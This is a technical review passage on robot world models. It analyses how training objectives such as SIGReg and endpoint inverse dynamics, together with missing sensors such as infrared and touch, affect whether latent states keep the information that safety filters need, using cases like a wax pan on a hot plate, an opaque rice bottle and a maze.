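Lemma 2 states that there are systems and data for which L_pred and SIGReg both reach their minimum while the encoder drops every unstable direction. The proof splits the state into a block u that contains all the unstable directions and a block s that is stable:

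uₜ₊₁ = A_u uₜ + Δ sₜ + B_u aₜ

sₜ₊₁ = A_s sₜ + B_s aₜ

Since u doesn't appear in the second line, the stable block can be predicted without it. Let the encoder keep only z = F_s s, where F_s is an invertible matrix. Multiplying the second line by F_s gives

zₜ₊₁ = F_s A_s F_s⁻¹ zₜ + F_s B_s aₜ

A linear predictor with these two matrices makes no error, so L_pred is zero. If s is Gaussian with mean zero and covariance Σ_s, choosing F_s = Σ_s^(−1/2) makes z a standard Gaussian, which is SIGReg's target. Both terms are then at their minimum, whatever the weight on SIGReg, and z contains no information about u.

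The smallest example that Toso and colleagues use has one coordinate of each kind:

uₜ₊₁ = 1.25 uₜ + aₜ

sₜ₊₁ = 0.85 sₜ + 0.6 aₜ

With random Gaussian actions of variance 1, the variance of s settles at 0.36 / (1 − 0.85²) ≈ 1.30. An encoder that outputs z = s/1.14 satisfies both losses perfectly, with the predictor zₜ₊₁ = 0.85 zₜ + 0.53 aₜ. But u can grow without limit, and z does not reflect this growth. If safety requires u to stay below 1, every value of z corresponds to both safe and unsafe states.

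Lemma 2 proves that the loss permits this failure, not that training always leads to it. In the same example, an encoder that keeps only u also predicts perfectly, because the first line doesn't contain s. L_pred is therefore the same whether the encoder keeps the coordinate that matters or the one that doesn't.

SIGReg can favor the wrong coordinate. Under random actions, u spreads out further at every step, so a batch with frames from several steps mixes narrow and wide Gaussians, and the mixture isn't Gaussian. The stable coordinate can settle into a fixed spread and fit SIGReg's Gaussian target better.

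The data may also favor the stable coordinate. In a trial of this example, Toso and colleagues started s with 30 times the spread of u. They consider this realistic because a policy that avoids catastrophic failure rarely produces large deviations along an unstable direction. With a one-number latent, training with SIGReg gave a model whose unstable direction was far from the true one, and its controller failed. The same happened with a linearized cart and pole, where the latent had three numbers for four state coordinates.

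The proof of Lemma 2 also requires the latent to have fewer numbers than the state. If a linear encoder outputs as many numbers as the state has coordinates, the latents can fill every dimension only if F is invertible, and then no information is lost. An encoder with 192 outputs has far more than a cart and pole need, but this protects the state information less than it seems to. *UR-JEPA* (2026) points out that SIGReg pushes latents to fill every dimension even if the data have fewer, and shadows and textures in a camera image can fill the remaining dimensions. *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (2026) finds that SIGReg can be small even when the latents are far from an isotropic Gaussian. A low SIGReg value is therefore not evidence that the encoder has kept a particular direction.

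### Reconstructing the actions

Toso and colleagues repair the loss with endpoint inverse dynamics. A small extra network D receives the first and last latents of a window of H steps and reconstructs all the actions in between. Its loss is the average squared error

L_EP = (1/H) Σₜ ‖D(z₀, z_H)ₜ − aₜ‖²

and it trains the encoder along with D. A collapsed encoder would give D the same input every time, so this term can also replace SIGReg as the protection against collapse.

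Theorem 1 concerns the ideal case in which D is linear and reconstructs every action exactly. Running the system for H steps gives

x_H = Aᴴ x₀ + C_H a

where a now stacks all H actions and C_H = [Aᴴ⁻¹B, …, AB, B]. The last latent is therefore F Aᴴ x₀ + F C_H a. For a given starting state, only the second part depends on the actions. If D can tell all action sequences apart, and the recordings contain sufficiently varied actions, then F C_H q is nonzero for every nonzero q. Every direction that actions can reach within H steps has the form v = C_H q, so Fv is nonzero as well. The encoder has kept every reachable direction, including any unstable ones among them.

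The length of the window matters. In the two-coordinate example, an encoder that keeps only s has no trouble with a window of one step, because the action is (s₁ − 0.85 s₀)/0.6. The loss is zero although u is missing. Over two steps, the same encoder provides one equation for two unknown actions:

s₂ − 0.7225 s₀ = 0.51 a₀ + 0.6 a₁

Many pairs of actions satisfy it, so exact reconstruction now requires the encoder to keep u too.

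By the same reasoning, a cart and pole, with four coordinates and one input, need a window of four steps, but Toso and colleagues trained with three. In the linearized system, three actions can't reach the direction in which the pole falls. (If they could, even four could not reach every direction.) An encoder could drop that direction and still reconstruct all three actions, so Theorem 1 alone doesn't explain why the repair worked in their experiments.

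A second theorem helps explain this. As the window grows, the actions' effect comes to lie mostly along the unstable directions. In the two-coordinate example, three random actions of variance 1 produce a variance of 5.0 along u and 0.8 along s, while ten produce 152 and 1.2. A decoder that reconstructs actions imperfectly will probably rely on their largest effects, which are the unstable ones. Toso and colleagues likewise treat the loss as a soft penalty and don't require it to reach zero.

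### Balancing, walking and finding the way

Toso and colleagues compared the objectives on three simulated tasks. In CartPole, the encoder received two successive images, the difference between them, and the true position, speed, angle and angular velocity. They ran ten trials of 300 steps for each combination of objective and controller, all with models from a single random seed.

The simplest controller is linear feedback, which replaces the predictor with its linear approximation around the upright position and computes one fixed matrix that turns latents into actions. The sampling planner refines its action sequences over ten rounds of 300 sequences, each ten actions long, and replans after every action. SafeDreamer's planner also refines sequences in rounds, but it includes a cost check that this one lacks. The gradient planner improves a single sequence by following the slope of the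 predicted result.

| Training objective (CartPole) | Linear feedback | Sampling planner | Gradient planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step prediction, SIGReg | 0% | 100% | 90% |
| Multi-step prediction, SIGReg | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| One-step prediction, endpoint inverse dynamics | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Multi-step prediction, both | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The planners kept the pole up using only latents. They couldn't have done this if the encoder had completely dropped the pole's tilt and its effects, for the reason given in the proof of Lemma 1. So the SIGReg latents did contain information about the tilt, but in a form that the linear controller could not use. CartPole therefore isn't an example of the total loss in Lemma 2.

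The predictor may be partly at fault. When Toso and colleagues gave the encoder the four physical numbers instead of images, endpoint inverse dynamics with a simple predictor scored 0% with linear feedback and 100% with the sampling planner. With a transformer as the predictor, linear feedback reached 80%. Giving the predictor five successive actions instead of one raised the multi-step SIGReg model's score from 0% to 40%. Linear feedback needs the predictor's slopes near the upright position to be accurate, whereas a planner that replans at every step can correct for errors. A safety check that relies on those slopes could fail along with the linear controller, even if planning with the model works almost perfectly.

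On Walker2D, a two-legged robot that has to walk forward, the SIGReg models still did poorly with sampling. The planner covered an average of 14.43 m with the true simulator and 9.15 m with endpoint inverse dynamics, but with SIGReg it covered only 0.06 m after one-step training and 0.66 m after multi-step training. The gap is too large to be noise, but it can't be attributed to the encoder alone, because the planner judged its plans with a network that decodes the physical state from the latent. Endpoint inverse dynamics also didn't keep the torso higher. The torso ended at an average height of 0.92 m, compared with 0.98 m for the one-step SIGReg model and 1.21 m with the true simulator.

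PointMaze, where a point has to reach a goal in a U-shaped maze, has no unstable directions to lose.

| Model (PointMaze) | Linear feedback | Sampling planner | Gradient planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| True simulator | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| Multi-step prediction, SIGReg | 60% | 90% | 100% |
| One-step prediction, endpoint inverse dynamics | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| Multi-step prediction, endpoint inverse dynamics | 80% | 90% | 90% |
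| Frozen DINOv2 features | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Frozen iBOT features | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| DINO-WM | 80% | 80% | 60% |

Each figure is based on ten trials, and SIGReg and endpoint inverse dynamics differ by one or two trials. This fits the theory, which gives no reason to expect a gap on a stable system. The frozen DINOv2 features did clearly worse with two of the three controllers, while features from iBOT, another pretrained vision network, did about as well as encoders trained for the task.

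On CartPole, no version with frozen DINOv2 features succeeded with linear feedback, even after endpoint inverse dynamics had trained a small network on top of them. With iBOT features, the same training gave 100% success. Toso and colleagues comment that this training can't recover what a frozen encoder has discarded. But lost information may not explain the failure, because the small network also received the four physical state variables directly, and one DINOv2 version scored 100% with the sampling planner. A better explanation may be that DINOv2's features moved 22 to 26 times as far as the physical state did, which makes the region around the upright position hard to model. iBOT's features moved about as far as the physical state.

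Without the physical numbers, the iBOT models that Toso and colleagues tested failed every trial with every controller, so the study's results are weak evidence about robots that have only a camera.

### What actions cannot change

Theorem 1 protects the directions that actions can reach. An obstacle's position isn't one of them. Add a coordinate q for the position of an obstacle that stands still, and let p be the robot's position:

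pₜ₊₁ = pₜ + aₜ

qₜ₊₁ = qₜ

No sequence of actions changes q, so every reachable direction has a zero in that coordinate. An encoder that keeps p and drops q still reconstructs every action exactly. It also predicts p without error, and if p has a Gaussian distribution, rescaling it satisfies SIGReg. All three losses are then at their minimum, but the latent doesn't determine whether the robot is touching the obstacle, because it is the same whether the obstacle is right in front of the robot or across the room.

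The theory doesn't contradict this, because q falls outside its assumptions. Lemma 1 assumes that actions can correct every deviation that never dies out. A deviation in q never dies out, since its λ is exactly 1, but actions can't correct it. The assumption is natural for balancing, but in collision avoidance it excludes most of what a robot might collide with.

Two effects can still keep the obstacle in the latent. First, if the obstacle blocks the robot, p depends on q during contact, so an encoder that omits q makes prediction errors. If the robot moves 0.1 units per step and is blocked in 1% of steps that otherwise look the same, the added error is about 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.1² ≈ 0.0001 per step, which is easy to overlook. A person who steps aside or a puddle that the robot drives through adds even less. Second, SIGReg favors variation that is easy to predict, such as the position of an obstacle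 that stands in a different place in each recording. Replacing SIGReg with endpoint inverse dynamics, as one version of the repair does, removes this second effect.

*Sensorimotor World Models* (Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf, 2026) made that replacement with a window of one step. In one test, the image contained a dot that the actions moved and a second dot that moved at random. The latents varied in only two directions, which matched the position of the first dot. The encoder left out the second dot because recording it would have increased the prediction error without helping to reconstruct the actions. Ivashkov and colleagues acknowledge that their method may discard information that later tasks need, but call this "a feature rather than a bug". That is often true for a planner in a cluttered room, but a safety filter would need the discarded information if the randomly moving object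 were a child.

Latents can also retain less information about things that actions influence only indirectly. In Push-T, the agent can turn the block only by pushing against it. Nonlinear probes explained 88% of the variance in the block's orientation from latents trained with one-step inverse dynamics and 99% from latents trained with SIGReg. Linear probes explained 66% and 93%, respectively.

SIGReg has the opposite weakness. With it, the standard objective can lose information about even the robot itself when something else in the image moves. In *CF-JEPA*, Byrd, Wright and Ha (2026) trained all models on images with two colored rectangles that slid along the edges without covering the task. The rectangles reduced LeWorldModel's success rate on Push-T from 96% to 1%. On Reacher, where a thin two-jointed arm has to reach a target, the rate fell from 86% to 7%, and a decoder trained on the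 frozen latents could not redraw the arm.

Byrd and colleagues' own model splits the latent into a controllable part, from which the model reconstructs the action, and an uncontrollable part, which has its own predictor without actions. The planner uses only the controllable part. This raised the success rate with rectangles to 87% on Push-T and 48% on Reacher. Byrd and colleagues assume that the uncontrollable part of the scene never affects the controllable part, and they write that a person working next to the robot would require an extension. In principle, a safety filter could read both parts of the latent and compare the robot's position with the person's, but the training doesn't ensure that the uncontrollable part records the person.

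Many planners don't look for obstacles in the latent. In *Sampling-based Kinodynamic Planning with World Models*, Gao, Yang and Kingston (2026) search for a path by growing a tree of latents predicted by DINO-WM. The best version of their planner solved 29 of 30 block-pushing problems on a real arm, compared with 23 for the usual sampling planner. Classical tree-growing planners check every state on a path for collisions. Gao and colleagues explain that the learned model has no such check, and that obstacles are implicit in the motion it predicts, because it predicts no motion into them.

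That is enough to find a way around a wall, because a branch of the tree that hits one makes no progress. If the wall is in the same place in every recording, the predictor can store its position in its weights, and the latent doesn't need to contain it. But when an obstacle gives way, the predicted motion continues through it, so nothing in the planner favors a path around a glass over one that knocks it over. As Gao and colleagues note, an earlier planner, L2RRT, did learn a collision classifier for its latents. Such a classifier works only if the latent still contains information about the obstacle, and in the maze experiment described later, a latent trained on next-latent prediction loses that information.

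## A hot pan and an opaque bottle whose hazards the camera does not show

In most cases so far, the camera showed the hazard, and the training objective influenced whether the encoder kept information about it. Kim and colleagues studied sensor loss in two kitchen tasks whose hazards a color camera does not show. In one, a robot arm must lift a pan of wax off a hot plate before the wax overheats. In the other, the arm must not tip an opaque bottle of rice.

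The pan has an estimation gap, because wax can look the same in color images at safe and unsafe temperatures. The bottle has a prediction gap, because spilled rice is easy to see but a full bottle looks the same as an empty one until the rice comes out.

### Wax over a hot plate

For the wax task, Kim and colleagues recorded 180 trajectories with color and infrared video and counted wax above 72 °C as unsafe. They trained two Dreamer-type world models, one that receives and reconstructs only color images and one that receives and reconstructs both color and infrared images. In both models, the safety classifier's error also trains the encoder, so safety labels helped shape even the color-only latent. The color-only model's failures are therefore hard to attribute to a training objective that left out heat.

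They trained a safety filter on each latent with the recursion that Nakamura and colleagues used. The filter switches control to a learned backup policy when the estimated margin falls below 0.3. In the test, the ordinary policy held the pan over the plate, so the pan came off only if the backup policy lifted it. The filter with infrared images lifted it in all 20 trials. The color-only filter left it on the plate in 17 of 20 (85%). A trial ended after a safe lift or when the model's own classifier labeled the state a failure, so some of the pans counted in the 85% may not have overheated.

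The models' forecasts over 16 steps, about five seconds, suggest what went wrong. Each model wrongly forecast a safe outcome in about 2% of cases, but the color-only model wrongly forecast a failure in 14.9%, compared with 0.4% for the model with infrared. In one recorded example, the color-only model forecast overheating after a safe lift. If a model predicts failure whether or not the arm lifts the pan, training a policy inside that model does little to encourage lifting.

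A simulation by the same team makes the fault easier to see. A small vehicle warms up inside a round hot region and cools down outside it. It is unsafe when its heat exceeds 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Inside the region, its color image shows no trace of heat. An overheated vehicle looks burnt only after it leaves, and it still looks burnt once it has cooled. The filter with infrared images steers the vehicle out of the region before it overheats. The color-only filter stops the vehicle inside, where the burn never becomes visible.

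The classifier's training labels came from the vehicle's true heat, so they did not reward hiding the damage. The classifier probably can't tell hot vehicles from cool ones inside the region and gives them all similar margins, but recognizes burnt vehicles outside it as unsafe. If so, only a path that leaves the region can end in a failure the classifier recognizes.

### Rice in an opaque bottle

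For the second task, Kim and colleagues recorded 650 trajectories with a bottle that was either full or empty. A touch sensor on the arm's gripper can register the load of a full bottle. The world model follows DINO-WM's design. The color-only version has the same architecture but receives zeros in place of the touch readings.

The filter works differently from the one for the pan:

1. A policy trained on demonstrations proposes 16 actions, which take about one second.
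2. The world model predicts the latents that would follow, and a classifier gives each one a probability of failure.
3. The filter compares the highest of these probabilities with a threshold.
4. If it is below the threshold, the arm carries out the first eight actions and the process repeats. Otherwise the arm stops moving.

The two models look almost equally good on recorded data, with F1 scores of 0.988 for color alone and 0.991 with touch. Their safety forecasts differed in only about 1% of cases, and the model with touch was right in about 75% of those. Most recorded moments are probably easy to forecast, because the bottle is nearly upright or the rice is already falling.

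The difference was much larger when Kim and colleagues had the arm tilt a full bottle, which they did 50 times. The color-only model assigned a failure probability below 0.2 to more than half of the action sequences that spilled rice.

Kim and colleagues call these forecasts miscalibrated and too optimistic, but low forecasts before spills don't prove it. If one bottle in five were full and they all looked alike, 0.2 would be the correct forecast for every bottle, so every spill would follow a forecast of 0.2. Even a perfectly calibrated color-only model couldn't tell which bottle would spill.

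### A lower bound on the information

To test for an estimation gap before building a filter, Kim and colleagues measure how much information each kind of image carries about the safety label. They train a linear probe and calibrate its probabilities. If q(Y|X) is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label Y after receiving the input X, then

I(Y;X) ≥ H(Y) − E[−log₂ q(Y|X)]

The last term is the probe's average log loss. It exceeds the true remaining uncertainty, H(Y|X), by the average KL divergence between the true and the predicted probabilities, which is never negative. An overconfident probe has a needlessly high loss, so calibrating it tightens the bound. Dividing by H(Y), the label's entropy, gives the share of the label's uncertainty that the input removes.

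| Input | Share of uncertainty removed (lower bound) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wax, color | 0.221 | 0.870 |
| Wax, infrared | 0.801 | 0.969 |
| Simulated vehicle, color | 0.182 | 0.864 |
| Simulated vehicle, infrared | 0.909 | 0.982 |
| Simulated vehicle, both | 0.903 | 0.981 |

For the wax, accuracy is only ten percentage points lower with the color camera than with the infrared camera. Accuracy greatly understates the difference because most cases are safe. By the information bound, infrared removes at least 80% of the uncertainty, while the probe finds enough information in color to remove only 22%.

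The simulation also shows how loose the bound can be. The vehicle's infrared brightness always rises with its heat, so the infrared image determines the label and the true share is 1, but the probe reaches only 0.909. Adding the color image lowers the estimate slightly, although a second image can't remove information.

### What probes miss

A failed linear probe doesn't prove that the information is absent. Suppose a latent has two independent numbers, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the pan is too hot exactly when they differ. The latent determines the predicate, but the best linear probe gives even odds for every latent, so its bound on the information is zero. A nonlinear probe can recover the predicate without error.

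Something similar happened in a trained model when *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) added a training target to a next-latent model. In the Two-Room navigation task, the change made positions harder to read with a linear probe but easier with a nonlinear one. A probe on a single latent can also miss a quantity that shows only in a sequence, such as speed. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) therefore also runs a nonlinear probe on three successive latents for the camera-based version of LeWorldModel. It compares every error with that of a control trained on shuffled targets, to check whether the latent helps the probe.

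So the value of 0.221 doesn't by itself prove that the color images lack information about the wax's temperature. Stronger evidence comes from the task's design, since the hazard is heat, which a color camera doesn't measure, and from the filter's failure to lift the pan.

A successful probe can also mislead, because it may detect something that is only correlated with the hazard. Color images can show that wax has melted, which is related to its temperature. If every recording used the same plate and the same amount of wax, the look of the melted wax might predict quite well whether it had passed the 72 °C limit. On a hotter plate, the wax could pass the limit before it looked that way. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews probing in language research, where it became popular, and describes various methodological limits.

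*What Can Latent World Models Know?* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more careful test, in which a simulated robot finger pushes objects that look identical but differ in mass, drag and stiffness. Before probing any latent, Tan and colleagues trained a separate network to measure how much of each property can be recovered from the raw observations. This network explained 78% of the variance in stiffness when it received the objects' motion, the finger's motion and touch.

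In next-latent models that received touch readings but did not have to predict them, a linear probe explained none of the variance in stiffness. When the model also had to predict future touch, the probe explained 50%. It explained 43% when the model received only images but had to predict touch. Training the model to predict touch therefore made stiffness far more readable from the latent than giving it touch as an input did. On recordings from real robots, force also stayed readable from the latent when the model both received it and had to predict it.

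Tan and colleagues also found that a probe's success at reading a property does not show whether the model's forecasts depend on it. In windows with contact, linear probes explained at most 14% of the variance in drag. Yet when an object glided freely, the model's predicted glides shortened with higher drag at almost exactly the right rate. Another model, trained with extra targets that made drag almost perfectly readable during glides, predicted that objects with more drag would glide farther. A filter that relies on simulated futures could fail in the same way even if a probe finds the hazard in the current latent.

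Probe scores are also a poor guide to how well a robot will perform. In *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026), four models of the block-pushing task Push-T had linear probe scores within about 0.03 of each other, but their success rates ranged from 49% to 93%.

### Predicting infrared from color

Kim and colleagues tried to repair the wax filter without giving the robot an infrared camera. They trained a third world model that receives only color images but has to reconstruct both color and infrared images. The infrared camera is then needed only to record the training data.

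| Filter | Pans lifted | Infrared brightness when the filter intervened |
|---|---|---|
| Color only | 3 of 20 | 0.587 ± 0.303 |
| Color and infrared as input | 20 of 20 | 0.695 ± 0.073 |
| Color as input, infrared as a training target | 20 of 20 | 0.522 ± 0.208 |

The new filter lifted the pan every time, but its encoder did not carry more information about whether the wax was too hot. The probe's bound was 0.15, in line with the color-only model. Both results can hold because the probe measures whether the filter can detect overheated wax, not whether it responds correctly by lifting the pan.

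Suppose two pans look the same, one with wax at 60 °C and the other at 80 °C. Leaving either pan on the plate warms it, and lifting either pan cools it. A latent that merges the two doesn't determine whether the wax is above 72 °C, but lifting is the better action in both cases. The backup policy can therefore be right without knowing the temperature. (The minimal systems of Sakcak and colleagues save information in the same way.)

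The model probably learns this effect from the infrared target. If it can't distinguish a pan at 60 °C from one at 80 °C, it minimizes the squared error by drawing the average, 70 °C. That average falls after a lift, so the model has to predict the fall to keep the error low. Reconstructing only color images provides a much weaker training signal about how lifting affects temperature. Kim and colleagues note that their experiments can't separate the benefit of a better latent from that of a better predictor.

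The missing information still affects when the repaired filter intervenes. The filter with infrared input intervened just before the limit, at a fairly constant brightness. The repaired filter intervened earlier on average, at temperatures that varied nearly three times as much. When the same latent state can correspond to a range of temperatures, a cautious filter has to act before the hottest of them passes the limit, so it will often lift a pan that could have stayed on the plate.

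The repaired model also had an F1 score of 0.943 on the 16-step forecasts, compared with 0.899 for the color-only model and 0.986 for the model with infrared input. These scores are weaker evidence than the trials on the arm, because they treat "safe" as the positive class and about 90% of the outcomes were safe. A model that always forecast safety would score about 0.947.

This repair works because the same action is correct at every temperature. It would fail if the arm had to turn a valve left when a hidden pressure was high and right when it was low. Two states with the same images would then require opposite actions, and no extra training target would let the robot determine which way to turn.

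### Fewer spills and fewer pours

For the rice bottle, Kim and colleagues left the world model unchanged and adjusted the filter's threshold by conformal calibration. They used the 50 recorded spills and aimed to accept at most 12% of the action sequences that would cause a spill. The procedure is short:

1. For each recorded spill, take the highest failure probability that the model predicted for it.
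2. Sort the 50 values from lowest to highest.
3. Use the sixth-lowest value as the threshold, and accept an action sequence only if its predicted failure probability is lower.

If a new spill comes from the same distribution as the recorded ones, its value is equally likely to take any of the 51 possible ranks, so it falls below the threshold with probability 6/51, or 11.8%. The threshold was 0.02 for the color-only model and 0.24 for the model with touch. The color-only filter has to stop the arm whenever the predicted risk reaches 2%, because its model gave several real spills a lower risk than that.

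| Outcome in 50 trials each | Color only | Color and touch |
|---|---|---|
| Full bottle, rice spilled | 14% | 14% |
| Empty bottle, pouring motion allowed | 18% | 60% |

Both filters let 7 of 50 full bottles spill, close to the target, but the color-only filter also stopped most of the harmless motions with an empty bottle. We would expect this from the proposition by Mootz and colleagues on contaminated fibers if full and empty bottles share a latent. The color-only filter allowed 14% of motions with a full bottle and 18% with an empty one, rates so close that it may not distinguish the bottles at all. Calibration controls how often a filter misses spills and how often it stops harmless motions, but only the touch readings let it make fewer mistakes overall.

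A 12% chance of accepting a spill is tolerable for rice but not for boiling oil. With 50 recorded failures, the lowest rate this method can guarantee without stopping every motion is 1/51, or about 2%. Guaranteeing 0.1% requires at least 999 recorded failures, and someone has to cause them deliberately or wait for them to happen.

The guarantee also fails if new spills differ from the recorded ones, for example because the bottle is different or the grain is finer. *When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes a filter that compares the latent the model predicted with the one inferred from the next observation, and becomes more cautious when the two differ more than expected. This should help when the predictor is wrong about something visible. It can't warn of the first spill from a full bottle, because nothing contradicts the prediction until rice comes out. An error about the wax's temperature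 may never become visible.

### Beliefs and memory

When the sensors don't show the whole state, the most a latent can contain is the probability of each possible state, given everything the robot has observed and done so far. This is called a belief. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, give the standard rule for updating it. For a finite number of states, the new belief after taking action a and observing o′ is

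b′(s′) ∝ O(o′ | s′) Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

T is the probability of moving from state s to state s′, and O is the probability of the observation in the new state. The sum predicts where the system has moved, and multiplying by O corrects this prediction using the new observation. Scaling the results to add up to 1 completes the update.

The belief is a sufficient statistic, which means that the best action depends on the history only through the belief. A latent that contains the belief therefore determines the probability of a hazard, but it determines whether the hazard is present only if that probability is 0 or 1.

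If a robot sees someone push a box behind the left of two crates, memory is enough to locate the box. Boxes don't move by themselves, so T keeps all the probability on the box being behind the left crate.

If a person hides there instead, memory helps for a while. If the person has a 10% chance of switching crates each second, always out of sight, the probability that they are behind the left crate after t seconds is ½ + ½ · 0.8ᵗ, which is 66% after 5 seconds and 55% after 10. A latent that still places the person on the left with certainty makes what Wang and colleagues call a stale-memory error, which is different from forgetting the person. They recommend testing whether a model's uncertainty grows while something is out of view. They also report that direct research on such memory failures in world-model safety is sparse, and that nobody has evaluated their proposed safeguards on world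 models.

Suppose the robot has no touch sensor when it picks up the opaque bottle, and half of all such bottles are full. Every image is equally likely whether the bottle is full or empty, so O is the same for both and cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to one. The belief therefore stays at 50% however many images the robot sees, and remembering earlier images doesn't help. If the arm had weighed the bottle even once, a recurrent encoder could retain the result, which would stay valid until someone filled or emptied the bottle.

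The pan of wax lies between these cases. If a robot sees the wax go onto a plate that warms it from 20 °C by 1 °C per second, it can infer from color images alone that the wax is at 70 °C after 50 seconds. The color-only model had little chance to learn this. Its training sequences covered about 21 seconds, and the filter learned from simulated futures that each started with five frames, less than two seconds of video. A longer memory might therefore close some of the estimation gap, although Kim and colleagues did not test this.

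Training also affects which beliefs a memory keeps. Lambrechts and colleagues trained recurrent networks to estimate the value of each action in tasks with hidden states, then measured the mutual information between the networks' memory and the correct belief. During training, this information grew for variables that mattered to the reward and fell for those that didn't. Agents with more information about the reward-relevant variables also got more reward. A robot that gets no reward for avoiding the person behind the crate may therefore lose track of them, even if its memory has room.

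### Extra sensors during training only

The infrared target is an example of privileged information, which is available during training but not when the robot runs. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PIGDreamer*, use it more broadly. Their method extends DreamerV3, and they compare it mainly with SafeDreamer, the earlier system that added costs to DreamerV3. (The first authors of the two papers are different people named Huang.)

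In PIGDreamer, the robot's policy receives only a latent built from small images from an onboard camera. During training, a second world model receives data from the simulator, such as the robot's velocity and the positions of hazards. The extra data helps in three ways:

- An additional encoder reads both the camera image and the simulator data. The training loss pulls the camera-only latent toward the latent of this encoder.
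- The networks that predict reward and cost receive latents that include the simulator data.
- So do the critics for reward and cost.

Huang and colleagues support the design with a theorem that the best achievable value, when computed from the true state and averaged over the belief, is never lower than when computed from the belief alone. They conclude that agents without privileged information underestimate risk.

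The inequality is correct for reward. Suppose a person stands in one of two corridors, with equal probability, and reaching the charger without touching them is worth 1. The true-state calculation assumes the robot knows which corridor is clear, so it gives a value of 1, while a robot that has to guess gets 0.5 on average. But the conclusion about risk applies the same maximum over actions to costs, as if the robot wanted to incur them. For a robot that tries to avoid contact, the true-state calculation gives a risk of 0 when the real risk is 0.5, so the privileged estimate is too low here.

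PIGDreamer's training largely avoids this problem because its critics estimate the costs of what the camera-based policy does, including its wrong guesses. The extra data can then make those estimates more accurate, even if the robot won't have it later.

On three tasks from the Guard benchmark, the results were as follows.

| Task | SafeDreamer reward | PIGDreamer reward | SafeDreamer cost | PIGDreamer cost |
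|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoalAnt8Hazards | 2.54 | 14.18 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| GoalAnt8Ghosts | 10.67 | 15.76 | 0.93 | 2.28 |
| GoalHumanoid8Hazards | 0.34 | 2.09 | 10.8 | 10.56 |
| Average | 4.52 | 10.68 | 4.24 | 4.59 |

Average reward rose by 136% with 28% more training time, but average cost also rose slightly. On this benchmark, the privileged data made the robots better at their tasks without making them safer overall. On Safety-Gymnasium, with a cost limit of 2, PIGDreamer's costs range from 0.93 to 2.01 in one of the paper's comparisons and from 0.4 to 12.5 in another.

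When Huang and colleagues removed the loss that aligns the latents but kept the other privileged parts, most of the improvement disappeared. Better critics alone helped little, so the main benefit came from changing what the encoder extracts from the camera image. This fits the results of Tan and colleagues, whose image-only model kept information about stiffness once it was trained to predict touch. In both cases, the images must already contain some trace of the missing quantity.

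Huang and colleagues also tried using privileged data more directly, by training a policy with full access to the simulator's data and having a camera-only policy imitate it. This did much worse. On Guard, the imitator's average reward was 1.08 and its average cost was 11.87, nearly three times SafeDreamer's. They attribute this to the gap between what the two policies can observe. With the rice bottle, for example, a teacher that knows the contents pours from empty bottles and leaves full ones upright, but a student that receives the same image in both cases can only learn to pour some of the time, and some of those bottles will be full.

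In PointButton1, a Safety-Gymnasium task with moving objects, PIGDreamer did no better than SafeDreamer. Huang and colleagues then gave the agent the privileged data directly, and its performance still did not improve. The data they had chosen did not help with that task, so training an encoder to infer it from images could not help either.

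## A block in a maze and three ways to use safety labels

A color camera does not show heat or the contents of an opaque bottle, and no training objective can change that. When the camera shows a hazard, a designer can use safety labels to train an encoder to keep that information. Mootz and colleagues compare three places to use these labels.

In the task, a ball rolls through a U-shaped maze toward a goal. In each episode, a block fills one of the maze's seven free cells, chosen at random. The encoders receive two successive camera images of 64 by 64 pixels, the difference between them, and the ball's exact position and velocity. Only the images show where the block is.

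One action consists of five pushes on the ball. If a filter refuses an action, the ball brakes instead. An action counts as a hazard if it leads to contact with the block or a wall, either while the ball is being pushed or while it brakes afterward. A hazard is therefore roughly an action that makes contact unavoidable for a robot that can only escape by braking. Mootz and colleagues recorded 3,000 episodes of 60 random actions each, and 16.8% of the actions were hazards.

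They built one filter on each of three latents:

- The planner latent comes from a world model that learns without safety labels. It is the model of Toso and colleagues, with next-latent prediction and endpoint inverse dynamics as its losses and 192 numbers in its latent. The labels train only a small classifier on top.
- The jointly trained latent comes from the same model with one more loss, the error of a network that predicts the safety label from the latent and the action. (SafeDreamer's cost prediction is a similar design.)
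- The safety latent comes from a second encoder that learns from the labels alone and leaves the world model unchanged. It has 20 numbers, of which 16 come from the images and four are the ball's position and velocity.

The planner always uses the original world model, so only the filter changes.

### Overlap

To measure how well each latent keeps safe actions and hazards apart, Mootz and colleagues sort 96,000 logged actions into cells. An algorithm called k-means groups nearby latents into 100 clusters, and nine bins group the actions by their net push. Each combination of a cluster and a bin is a cell. The overlap is the share of safe actions whose cell also holds a hazard. If cell j holds aⱼ safe actions and bⱼ hazards, then

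overlap = (sum of aⱼ over cells with bⱼ ≥ 1) / (sum of aⱼ over all cells)

A filter that gives one verdict per cell and accepts no logged hazard must refuse every cell with bⱼ ≥ 1, including all aⱼ safe actions in that cell. The overlap is therefore the smallest share of safe actions such a filter can refuse, and a filter that refuses exactly these cells achieves it.

If we treat each latent in the earlier example of 1,000 car states as a cell, the overlap is the 11% of safe states that a strict filter had to reject.

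The overlap also depends on cell size. With one cell, the overlap is 1 for every latent, and with a separate cell for every action it is 0. The 900 cells in this study hold 107 actions on average, about 18 of them hazards, so a latent unrelated to safety would have an overlap close to 1. Mootz and colleagues repeated the count with fewer and with more clusters, using several random partitions.

| Latent | 50 clusters | 100 clusters | 200 clusters |
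|---|---|---|---|
| Planner latent | 0.97–1.00 | 0.96–0.97 | 0.84–0.86 |
| Jointly trained latent | 1.00 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.78–0.81 |
| Safety latent | 0.52–0.54 | 0.44–0.46 | 0.37 |

The safety latent has by far the lowest overlap at every resolution. The other two differ only slightly, and which one has less overlap depends on the resolution, so there is little evidence that either is better.

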